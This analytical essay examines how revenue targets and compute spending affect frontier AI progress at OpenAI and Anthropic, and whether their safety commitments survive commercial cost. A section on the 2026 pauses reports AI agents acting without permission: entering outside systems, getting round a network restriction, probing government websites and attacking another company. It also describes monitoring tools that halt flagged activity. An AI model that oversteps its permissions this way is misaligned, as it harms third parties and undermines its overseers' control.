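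Two press reports from that month suggest otherwise. In one, reposted by techyes, a journalist heard that OpenAI had planned to launch later in December but moved the date up because of competition. In the other, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, reposted by aggregoctt, some employees reportedly asked for a later release to allow more time to improve the model. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but the executives had an obvious interest in making the launch look calm and planned.

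The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a company can spend many months on a model and still release it two weeks early. Search Engine Land reports that Altman's memo said a new reasoning model would arrive the following week and already outperformed Gemini. If he meant GPT-5.2, which is likely, the model was nearly finished when he declared the code red, so the code red can't have caused its main training run. Competition may have shortened final improvements and testing by up to three weeks, which could matter for safety, but it didn't speed up OpenAI's underlying research.

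### The targets OpenAI missed

OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to have one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but missed that goal. Palazzolo and Drew's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate* put the figure at 910 million, a record but 9% short. OpenAI also missed its annual revenue target and several monthly ones in early 2026, according to City AM's *OpenAI fails to hit growth targets ahead of IPO*. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* (2026) describes the early 2026 shortfall as a missed first-quarter target. All of this comes from leaks, and neither City AM nor The Decoder says how large the revenue shortfalls were.

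The reported reaction mostly concerned money. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, worried that the company might be unable to pay for its compute contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough, and directors questioned the deals for new data centres. OpenAI also rewrote its agreement with Microsoft to cap the revenue it shares, and Chivers (2026) suggested in *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* that this might be an attempt to improve its income. Sam Altman and Friar replied that they were "aligned on buying as much compute as we can".

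These reports don't describe OpenAI starting or stopping a research project, or moving a release date, because of the missed targets. If the directors' doubts had prevailed, the capabilities team would have had less compute. A missed target can therefore slow model development or speed it up, depending on whether a company responds by spending less or by selling more.

OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. That implies about $6.7 billion in the second quarter. If sales stay at November's pace of $50 billion a year, fourth-quarter revenue will be roughly $12.5 billion. Those three quarters total about $29 billion, so with the first quarter included, OpenAI should easily pass the $30 billion target for 2026 that The Decoder reported in the spring.

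Yet by December OpenAI was nearly 20% below its internal outlook. Unless the two reports used different measures, its managers had presumably raised their plans after the strong third quarter. A good quarter may therefore relieve the pressure on staff only briefly, because managers base the next target on it.

The fourth-quarter shortfall most directly connects a model with a revenue target, but in this case the model affected the revenue. Hindustan Times reports that people familiar with the matter largely blamed the shortfall on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester quoted by Forlini "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming, though he praised its ability to operate a computer. Competition was also growing, but Google's Neon model came out in late November and Amazon's Ergo in December, too late to explain weak sales in October.

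OpenAI was by then preparing models for markets such as cybersecurity and planning to show advertisements to more users. It was already selling cybersecurity products and advertisements before the poor autumn, so these plans were not necessarily a response to the shortfall. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal safety tests, which may have left it with less to sell. Neither Forlini nor Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI moved researchers, cancelled a project or changed a release date after sales fell behind.

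It is also too early to expect much evidence of that kind. If OpenAI's managers decided in December to move compute from long-range research to a replacement for GPT-6.2, customers would not see the new model for some time.

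## Whether more revenue makes frontier models improve faster

Revenue can improve a frontier model only indirectly. Sales, or the expectation of sales, bring in money that the company spends on compute, which researchers use to make a better model. More revenue speeds this up if money is the main limit on progress. It helps much less if no chips are for sale, if a data centre is still waiting for electricity, or if researchers have no good ideas to test.

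### What Anthropic was short of

In 2025 Anthropic's compute cost $7.3 billion, according to Mint. This was far more than its revenue, so it depended on investors to pay for it. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. thezvi puts its cash flow for those six months at a positive $3.9 billion. On 30 June it still held about $132 billion, almost as much as it had raised in total. At the first half's rate of spending, those reserves would have paid for more than seven years of compute even with no revenue.

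Anthropic's spending on compute rose more slowly than its revenue until the third quarter of 2026, when it jumped to about $9.9 billion, more than in the entire first half of the year. A company short of cash would probably have spent more as soon as it had the money, so Anthropic seems to have been waiting for capacity. The Indian Express reports that the company expects compute costs to keep rising as more capacity becomes available. Outsiders can't tell from the accounts whether a shortage of chips, buildings or electricity caused the wait.

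Anthropic's own caution probably contributed to its shortage of compute in 2026. Fear of a revenue shortfall had kept Amodei from ordering more capacity when the company's sales were much smaller. If Anthropic had expected more revenue in 2025, it might have had more compute a year later.

Expected revenue also matters to suppliers. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments of $269.4 billion, about twice its June reserves. Those companies have to build data centres well before Anthropic pays for most of the capacity, so they need to believe it will have the money. Lenders have some doubts. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below the investment grade that many cautious funds require.

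OpenAI relied even more on expected sales. Epoch AI estimates that it earned $6 billion between August and December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model, and spent $4 billion on the compute that served customers. That left $2 billion for everything else. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute for the year was about $9 billion, or $3.75 billion for five months at an even rate. Investors covered the gap because they expected sales to grow.

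### What the published compute totals count

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from about $450 billion to $900 billion. They differ mainly in what they include:

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About $450bn | Cloud computing agreements in the September draft prospectus |
| Over $475bn | The same kind of agreements in the public prospectus of October |
| Over $750bn | Those agreements plus leases of chips |
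| Up to $807bn | Computing power, chips and data centres, including conditional deals |
| $900.9bn | All purchase commitments and leases on 30 September |

The Wall Street Journal calculated the first three totals, and The New York Times calculated the $807 billion. Individual contracts, which add up to $475.9 billion, account for essentially all of the Journal's $475 billion. Anthropic has committed to pay at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. It may also pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX, and up to $86 billion to the smaller cloud providers Nscale and Lambda. The Journal's earlier total was smaller because the draft gave lower figures for Google and Microsoft.

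The $807 billion is a maximum because some of the payments depend on conditions, such as how much capacity a supplier delivers. The $900.9 billion comes from a later set of accounts and probably includes deals that Anthropic added in the autumn.

Anthropic owes the three large cloud providers $269.4 billion and must pay most of it whether or not it uses the capacity, which makes this the most important figure if the company is worried about its sales. For researchers, suppliers' rights matter too. SpaceXAI has the same right as Anthropic to end their agreement, so Anthropic could lose capacity that it needs and can afford.

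### Taking chips from other users

A company that pays more for compute may be taking it from another developer. SpaceX, for example, built data centres very quickly and then, according to Epoch AI, changed its business model to rent some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. SpaceXAI also develops frontier models, so when Anthropic rents that capacity, it is using its revenue to move chips from one frontier developer to another. This may help Anthropic more than it helps the frontier as a whole.

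Frontier companies still have a good deal of room to increase their share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI had around 10% or somewhat more at the end of 2025. World capacity was then equivalent to about 20 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their shares quickly for a few years by outbidding other users. After that, they can use more revenue to buy more compute only if the world produces more chips and power.

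Money has a weak effect on the total supply of chips within a single quarter but a strong one over several years, because demand increases production. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown that people would use and pay for language models.

### Research, training and serving customers

AI companies divide their compute between research, large training runs and serving customers. The best public figures, which Epoch AI took from press reports, are for OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on serving customers and $1 billion on research compute, a cost it spread over several years. Roughly 70% of this spending therefore went to developing models.

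Most of that development money paid for experiments. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs, excluding trial runs, for the models OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It concluded that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments rather than to final runs or serving customers. It also found that final training runs were a small share of R&D compute spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than long training runs do, so they account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

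By 2025 customers were taking a larger share. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's plan to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 was roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. The $9 billion for R&D would be a little over half of that. But R&D spending had still risen by about 80% in a year, from around $5 billion. (The $5 billion is higher than the press figures for 2024 suggest, probably because OpenAI had spread some research costs over later years.)

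Products therefore took a larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 without reducing the amount left for research, because customers' payments and the investment they attracted let the company buy much more. In this case, at least, critics who say that products divert compute from research are only partly right. Diversion is more plausible over a few months, when capacity is fixed and a company with a surge of customers has to turn some away or take chips from researchers.

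Commercial pressure can also lead a company to use less compute for a particular model. GPT-5 had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5, the model before it. OpenAI had found that it could improve models through post-training with little compute. Epoch AI thinks that scaling up post-training further would have taken more time, and that OpenAI probably decided against it because of market pressure. If this outside inference about OpenAI's motives is right, customers got a new model sooner because of competition, but a less capable one than OpenAI could have released a few months later.

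### Revenue and the capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale, so people can compare models that were given different tests. The best score rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI separately estimates a rise of 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026.

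Revenue grew much less evenly than the index. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Revenue therefore rose about fifteenfold in two years and then grew even faster, while the index kept rising at about the same pace.

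Some of the acceleration in combined revenue comes from adding together two companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with $9 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, although neither company has sped up.

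One explanation for the steady index is that revenue has no effect on the pace of improvement. Better methods would set the pace, and companies would earn more from the results. Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted held-back results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the cause was reasoning models, a new method. OpenAI released the first of these in 2024, before most of the growth in revenue.

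The steady index is also what diminishing returns would produce. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points:

| Growth in compute over a year | Points added |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 3-fold | 14 |
| 5-fold | 21 |
| 9-fold | 29 |

In this example, a company has to triple its compute every year to gain about 14 points a year, and multiply it by nine every year to gain twice as many. OpenAI increased its compute spending two-and-a-half- to threefold in 2025 and planned to triple it in 2026. The 30 points are an assumption chosen to match those figures, and the example leaves out better methods and cheaper chips. But it shows how revenue could grow enormously while the index rose at a steady rate.

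The same table supports a third interpretation, that companies need revenue just to maintain the current pace. If they stopped buying more compute, the gain in the first row would be zero. A small increase in revenue would then make little difference, but losing most of it would slow progress a lot. People who say that extra revenue hardly speeds up progress and people who say that progress depends on revenue could both be right.

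The third interpretation seems the most likely. Companies still improve their methods mostly by running experiments, which now cost billions of dollars a year. However, compute grew and methods improved at the same time, so the index can't separate their effects.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The index covers the best public models from all companies. For a single company, the best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, the efficiency of training methods, staff surveys and the cost of running AI agents.

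METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. On that index, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

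The result depends on which models and tests the researchers count. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the tests, and 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models.

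That lower figure helps explain why the public index showed no similar jump. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. A company can also double its own pace by catching up with rivals and overtaking them, without doubling the pace of the frontier. Anthropic's newest models were also unreleased, so the public index did not yet include some of their progress.

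METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. By that estimate, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Employees were mostly using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI would soon do more research on its own.

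Outsiders can't check much of this, partly for commercial reasons. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

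KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also criticised Anthropic's public risk report from August for understating the acceleration, which makes it less likely that METR was repeating the company's view. The finding of some acceleration looks solid, but the exact size and the 80% figure don't.

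### The compute behind AI assistance

METR ruled out one explanation, that Anthropic's training compute had started growing faster. Training compute can keep growing at its old rate and still be necessary for progress. METR's finding also doesn't rule out a large increase in the compute researchers use for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this increase probably happened. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and R&D compute runs the tests. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, a company has a strong reason to buy twice as much compute for their experiments, because otherwise many of their new ideas would have to wait to be tested.

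Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which better methods depend on research labour, *L*, and R&D compute, *C*:

progress = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

| Research labour | R&D compute | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

Doubling labour while compute stays the same makes progress only 46% faster. Doubling both makes it twice as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of that speedup and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% should be divided the same way, AI's help with the work accounts for 44% of Anthropic's acceleration and extra R&D compute for 36%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below 50%.

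The argument assumes that Anthropic did what it had a strong incentive to do, which may not be true. If chips were scarce in 2026, as the company's spending suggests, it may have been unable to double its research compute without taking capacity from paying customers. In that case, AI would deserve more of the credit. But METR saw no sign that a lack of experiment compute would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, which suggests that the company could get the compute its researchers needed.

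AI assistance requires compute, which costs money. Ghaffary reports that in August Anthropic had more than 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time. A company with less money could run fewer agents, so revenue may have contributed to the acceleration even if AI assistance caused nearly all of it.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and Greenblatt's formula suggests a reason to doubt them. With the same compute, twelve times the labour would make progress almost four times as fast, well above METR's estimate of 1.9. Greenblatt had already questioned an earlier claim of this kind in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, where he thought it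 very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

But some experts had also underestimated the speed-up. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

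### Whether customers for coding models helped

Programming is one of the skills that customers pay most for, and it also makes up much of the work of AI research. A company that trains a model to sell to programmers therefore gets a better tool for its own staff. If that tool helps them build the next model faster, commercial demand for coding has sped up frontier development, even if no manager intended it to.

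The timing is consistent with revenue speeding up progress. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. Most of the money came from companies that built Claude into their own products. The acceleration that METR measured began that October. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day as before, but it calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

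However, Anthropic would probably have wanted a good coding model even without customers. Thezvi sees a plan in the company's prospectus to have AI systems improve their successors, and that plan depends on models that program well. Anthropic's staff also get new models before customers do. The company's chart of engineers' output shows separate dates for internal access to Claude Mythos Preview and for the model's release. The most capable models in METR's study were still unreleased, so customers had not yet paid to use them.

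Commercial demand most likely helped by providing money and by making coding a safe priority, since managers could agree to improve Claude's programming even if they disagreed about whether Anthropic was mainly a business or a research project. To separate the commercial motive from the research motive, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic chose when the two conflicted. For example, it might have had to choose between improving Claude's use of customers' business software and improving its ability to design machine learning experiments. Anthropic has published no such example.

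### With and without revenue

The effect of revenue depends on whether one imagines removing the revenue itself or only the targets. If OpenAI and Anthropic had the same products, customers, investors and contracts, but their managers never set revenue targets, they could still buy almost as much compute. Investors and suppliers respond to expected sales, and customers would pay for better models with or without a target. Some projects and release dates would change. The evidence doesn't show whether the frontier would move slightly slower because managers felt less urgency, or slightly faster because researchers had more time for risky ideas and longer training runs.

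If nobody had been able to sell AI, there would have been no boom after ChatGPT, and investors would have had little reason to pay for compute on the present scale. Governments and rich donors might have replaced some of the money, but probably not tens of billions of dollars a year. Researchers would still have found better methods, but more slowly, because they could have tested far fewer of them.

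Much of the evidence that revenue speeds up AI is about the industry as a whole. It shows that frontier models have improved faster than they would have without commerce, but it gives little reason to think that abolishing revenue targets at the existing companies would slow progress much.

DeepSeek seems to be an example of a developer that needs few sales, since a hedge fund paid for its early work. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that it had produced a model close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, "for a good deal less cost". He also credited it with real technical improvements, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. Amodei ran a competing company and was arguing for limits on chip sales to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement and to stress the danger of its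 catching up.

Developers behind the frontier can match a given capability for less, in large part because they do it later. Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that waits seven months pays about 45% of the original cost, and one that waits ten months pays about 32%. The follower also knows which approach worked. Epoch AI points out that companies at the frontier have to spend heavily to find out which of many plausible lines of research are worth pursuing. OpenAI was spending roughly ten times as much on compute as MiniMax or Z.ai.

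DeepSeek was also well funded. Amodei cited reports that it had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, which he thought put it within a factor of two or three of the large American AI companies. Nvidia had developed those chips largely for commercial customers. DeepSeek shows that a developer with a rich backer and few customers can follow closely and contribute its own ideas. Such a developer would have to stay in the lead for several generations of models to show that sales are unnecessary at the frontier, and none has done so since compute began to cost billions of dollars a year.

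## Whether safety commitments hold when they cost revenue

Frontier developers depend on sales to stay at the frontier, and caution loses them customers, delays their models or narrows their lead. Since 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic have both weakened some of their safety commitments, and both have also held back work that would have earned them money. Commercial pressure doesn't necessarily explain every weakened commitment, or good intentions every delay.

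### Cheap promises and costly ones

In September 2026 Sam Altman said that, given everything happening with safety, it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". He gave up very little money for this apparent caution because, as Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* points out, OpenAI had already indicated that it would probably not be ready to list until 2027.

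Keeping a safety commitment is stronger evidence that a company puts safety first when the commitment costs revenue, because companies that put sales first are then much less likely to keep it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose half of all AI companies put safety first and half put sales first. If a promise costs almost nothing, perhaps 90% of the safety-first companies and 80% of the sales-first companies keep it. Seeing a company keep that promise should raise the estimated chance that it puts safety first from 50% to only 53%. If the promise is expensive, perhaps 70% of the safety-first companies but only 10% of the sales-first companies keep it, and the estimate rises to 88%.

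A company may drop a safety commitment because it reduces sales, because it was badly designed, or because people inside the company quarrelled. The change is good evidence of commercial pressure only if the other explanations are weaker.

### The compute OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to this and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI broke up the team the same month, after team leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned.

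The promise was smaller than it sounded because it was for a fixed amount: 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, it owed the team 20, or an average of five a year. If its capacity then tripled every year, five units would have been 5% of the total in the first year and less than 1% in the third. OpenAI had not set a yearly schedule, so it could have argued that most of the compute was due later, but it closed the team during the first of the four years.

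Chips were scarce after ChatGPT's success, so keeping the promise would have left fewer for serving customers and training new models. However, the managers who refused the requests may have cared more about new models than about sales. Relations inside the company were also bad. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. The company did not keep its safety promise when compute was short, but commercial pressure is only one of several plausible reasons.

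### Shorter testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing of its most powerful models from months to days. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, while some testers of o3, a reasoning model, had less than a week. People familiar with the process told the newspaper that OpenAI made the change because of competition.

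OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation works well for some tests, because a computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a model in hours, where people would need weeks. It helps less when nobody yet knows what to ask. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months, and a tester with a week would probably have missed them.

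OpenAI had not promised a minimum number of testing days, so it did not break a rule. But the testing schedule is better evidence of commercial pressure than the missing compute, because people involved in the testing named competition as the cause, and OpenAI's technical explanation covers only part of the work. The sources were anonymous, and testers may not know why managers chose a launch date.

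### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI revised its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in the same month. Under the new version, OpenAI might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

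There is a reasonable argument for this. If a rival's unprotected model already gives an attacker 90% of the help that OpenAI's could, OpenAI's safeguards can prevent only the remaining 10%, while OpenAI still loses every customer who dislikes them. But if companies follow this argument, the least careful one at the frontier can cause the others to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards stronger than that company's, though possibly not by much.

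Anthropic had given itself a similar option before OpenAI did, in a footnote to its October 2024 policy. Both companies acknowledged in advance that a commitment might become too expensive to keep if competitors did not keep it too, but this doesn't show how either would act if a rival cut its protections.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for the protections it had ready. Under Version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The company replaced the old commitment with Frontier Safety Roadmaps. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026), an essay by a software engineer who uses Claude, describes these as goals that Anthropic publishes and then grades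 itself on.

Suppose Anthropic is about to train a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, its protections aren't ready, and a rival is equally advanced. Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to wait, but its 2026 policy allows it to go ahead.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to Time. He said that commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that the world would not be safer if Anthropic stopped while the rest of the industry carried on. His reasoning matches Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a leader cuts its safety precautions because a rival is close behind. Kaplan cited competition rather than revenue, and a laboratory with no customers could have given the same reason. But if Anthropic falls behind, it loses the sales that pay for its compute.

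Tech Trenches compares the policy's history with Anthropic's valuation. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the commitment, $183 billion in September 2025, when the commitment still stood, and $380 billion when it removed the commitment. The essay acknowledges that these dates don't prove a cause. They are weak evidence, because a company growing this fast will have a higher valuation at almost any later policy change. Investors had also completed their $30 billion purchase of shares on 12 February, before Anthropic published the new version on 24 February, so the purchase did not depend on the new version being public.

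Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, had expected companies to revise their early safety rules. Companies had explicitly labelled many of those rules exploratory or preliminary, so a revision by itself is not surprising and may have a more innocent explanation.

An earlier revision fits this explanation fairly well. Anthropic's policy sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and in 2023 the company promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force did not contain the full ASL-4 definition. Anthropic called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to its October 2024 revision. The company had general capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed tests for early warning signs that it had promised. Those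 tests may have been harder to design than expected. A commercial motive is also possible, because waiting for them would have delayed an important model.

The February 2026 change is harder to explain as a technical correction, because a model is no safer to train when a rival is close, whatever researchers learn about testing. Kaplan's explanation points to competitive pressure, which makes this the clearest case of a company giving up a safety commitment because it expected the commitment to become too costly.

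Later changes went in the other direction. In November 2026, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it required before training its next generation of models, and he did not make this depend on what rivals did.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at several companies got into outside computer systems without permission, mostly in tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed some work afterwards. OpenAI gave the dates of its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra. The main sources on Anthropic's measures are Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

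| Decision | Trigger | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training, August | Its agents attacked another company | Two weeks for training aimed at products; until 28 August for its largest planned run | No figure |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training, August | Its models acted without permission in tests | Several weeks | About 150 product engineers changed teams; work on new features stopped |
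| OpenAI pauses most work on its top models, September | Its agents went beyond their permissions again | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | No figure |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in safety tests | Indefinite | Loss of a launch planned for October |
| Anthropic delays its next large training run, November | No specific incident | At least six weeks | No figure; a smaller lead is likely |

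OpenAI's August pause probably cost it little revenue. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its revenue for the quarter still rose by about half. Even a company that cared only about money might have paused, because after an attack on another business, more incidents could have brought lawsuits, new rules and frightened customers.

The September pause was much broader. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, where inference means running a finished model. The Press Trust of India reported that the trigger was an agent that had got round a network restriction on 20 September, while the Associated Press pointed to earlier attempts to probe government websites. OpenAI stopped this work while trying to catch up with Anthropic, which makes the decision more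 impressive. But it did not publish the cost of the pause, and it was selling another model, GPT-6.2, before the end of November.

In August, Anthropic moved about 150 people, roughly 3% of its workforce, off product work. According to Axios, the engineers went to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each group had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work. Customers also pay for reliability, so some of this work would have been worth doing anyway. Stopping new features is a more convincing sacrifice, because new features are how product engineers normally contribute to sales.

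OpenAI has also made one kind of pause automatic. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and stop the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic said it had built a similar tool. An automatic rule withstands commercial pressure better than a promise to use good judgement, because no manager has to weigh a delay against a launch date while an alert is open. Managers can still weaken the rule by reducing the kinds of behaviour that trigger an alert.

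The pauses show that companies did slow particular pieces of work, at least for weeks and at least after embarrassing incidents. Some analysts and experts therefore go too far in saying that no leading laboratory would slow down if this risked helping its rivals, a view reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Axios notes, however, that neither company stopped developing AI altogether.

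### GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's missing revenue

Holding back a nearly finished model usually costs more than postponing a training run, since the company has already paid for most of the work and could start selling within weeks. OpenAI held back such a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) attributes the decision to poor results in safety evaluations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns and that the company wanted to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

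This is OpenAI's strongest case of restraint. The company gave up a planned product because of internal test results, before any customer had suffered harm. However, a model that goes beyond its instructions is also a bad product. If it deleted a customer's files or broke into a supplier's network, the customer would blame OpenAI. Giving up the product therefore served long-term sales as well as safety, although it hurt sales that autumn.

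OpenAI was behind its revenue targets by December. In an account carried by Hindustan Times, the Wall Street Journal largely blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2 and did not mention GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had shelved. Shelving Astra could have contributed to the shortfall only if OpenAI's managers had counted on the model in their outlook for the quarter and had not corrected the outlook afterward. They had time to correct it, since they made the decision three days before the quarter began.

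A new model would have had to raise OpenAI's annualised revenue by about 24% to close the revenue shortfall, which a very popular one might have done. But GPT-6.1 Astra might equally have disappointed users, as GPT-6.2 did, or caused an accident that drove them away.

NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* says that in October, just after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI disclosed a projected revenue gap of around $20 billion. This is probably the difference between OpenAI's own count of its revenue and a higher count it prepared for comparison with Anthropic. If so, it does not reflect lost sales. These reports do not establish that shelving Astra caused any of the gap.

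### Models that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's best-known act of restraint is its decision not to release the first Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. TIME's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic* said this had probably cost the company billions of dollars. That estimate assumes Claude would have been about as successful as ChatGPT, though Anthropic then had only about 50 employees. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Anthropic also had no large compute bills to pay in 2022, so the case is weak evidence of what it would do under its present contracts.

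Claude Mythos is a better test. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic held the model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. From April, about 40 companies could use it through a restricted programme. The model was good at finding security holes in widely used software, so Anthropic had an obvious safety reason to limit access.

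But the restriction may also have helped the business. Shakarian, an expert quoted in Fortune (2026), thought that working closely with selected companies "plays really well" with chief security officers, who often decide whether a large company may use an AI product. Richard Whaling, a researcher at a cybersecurity start-up, suspected that Anthropic had more than safety in mind. Anthropic may also have restricted access because it was short of compute and a very large model is expensive to run.

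The cost is also hard to see in Anthropic's revenue, which grew by about 145% in the second quarter, while Mythos was mostly unavailable. Releasing it early might have made growth faster, but Anthropic was selling so much else that it could easily afford to wait. A company with weak sales would have found the same decision much harder.

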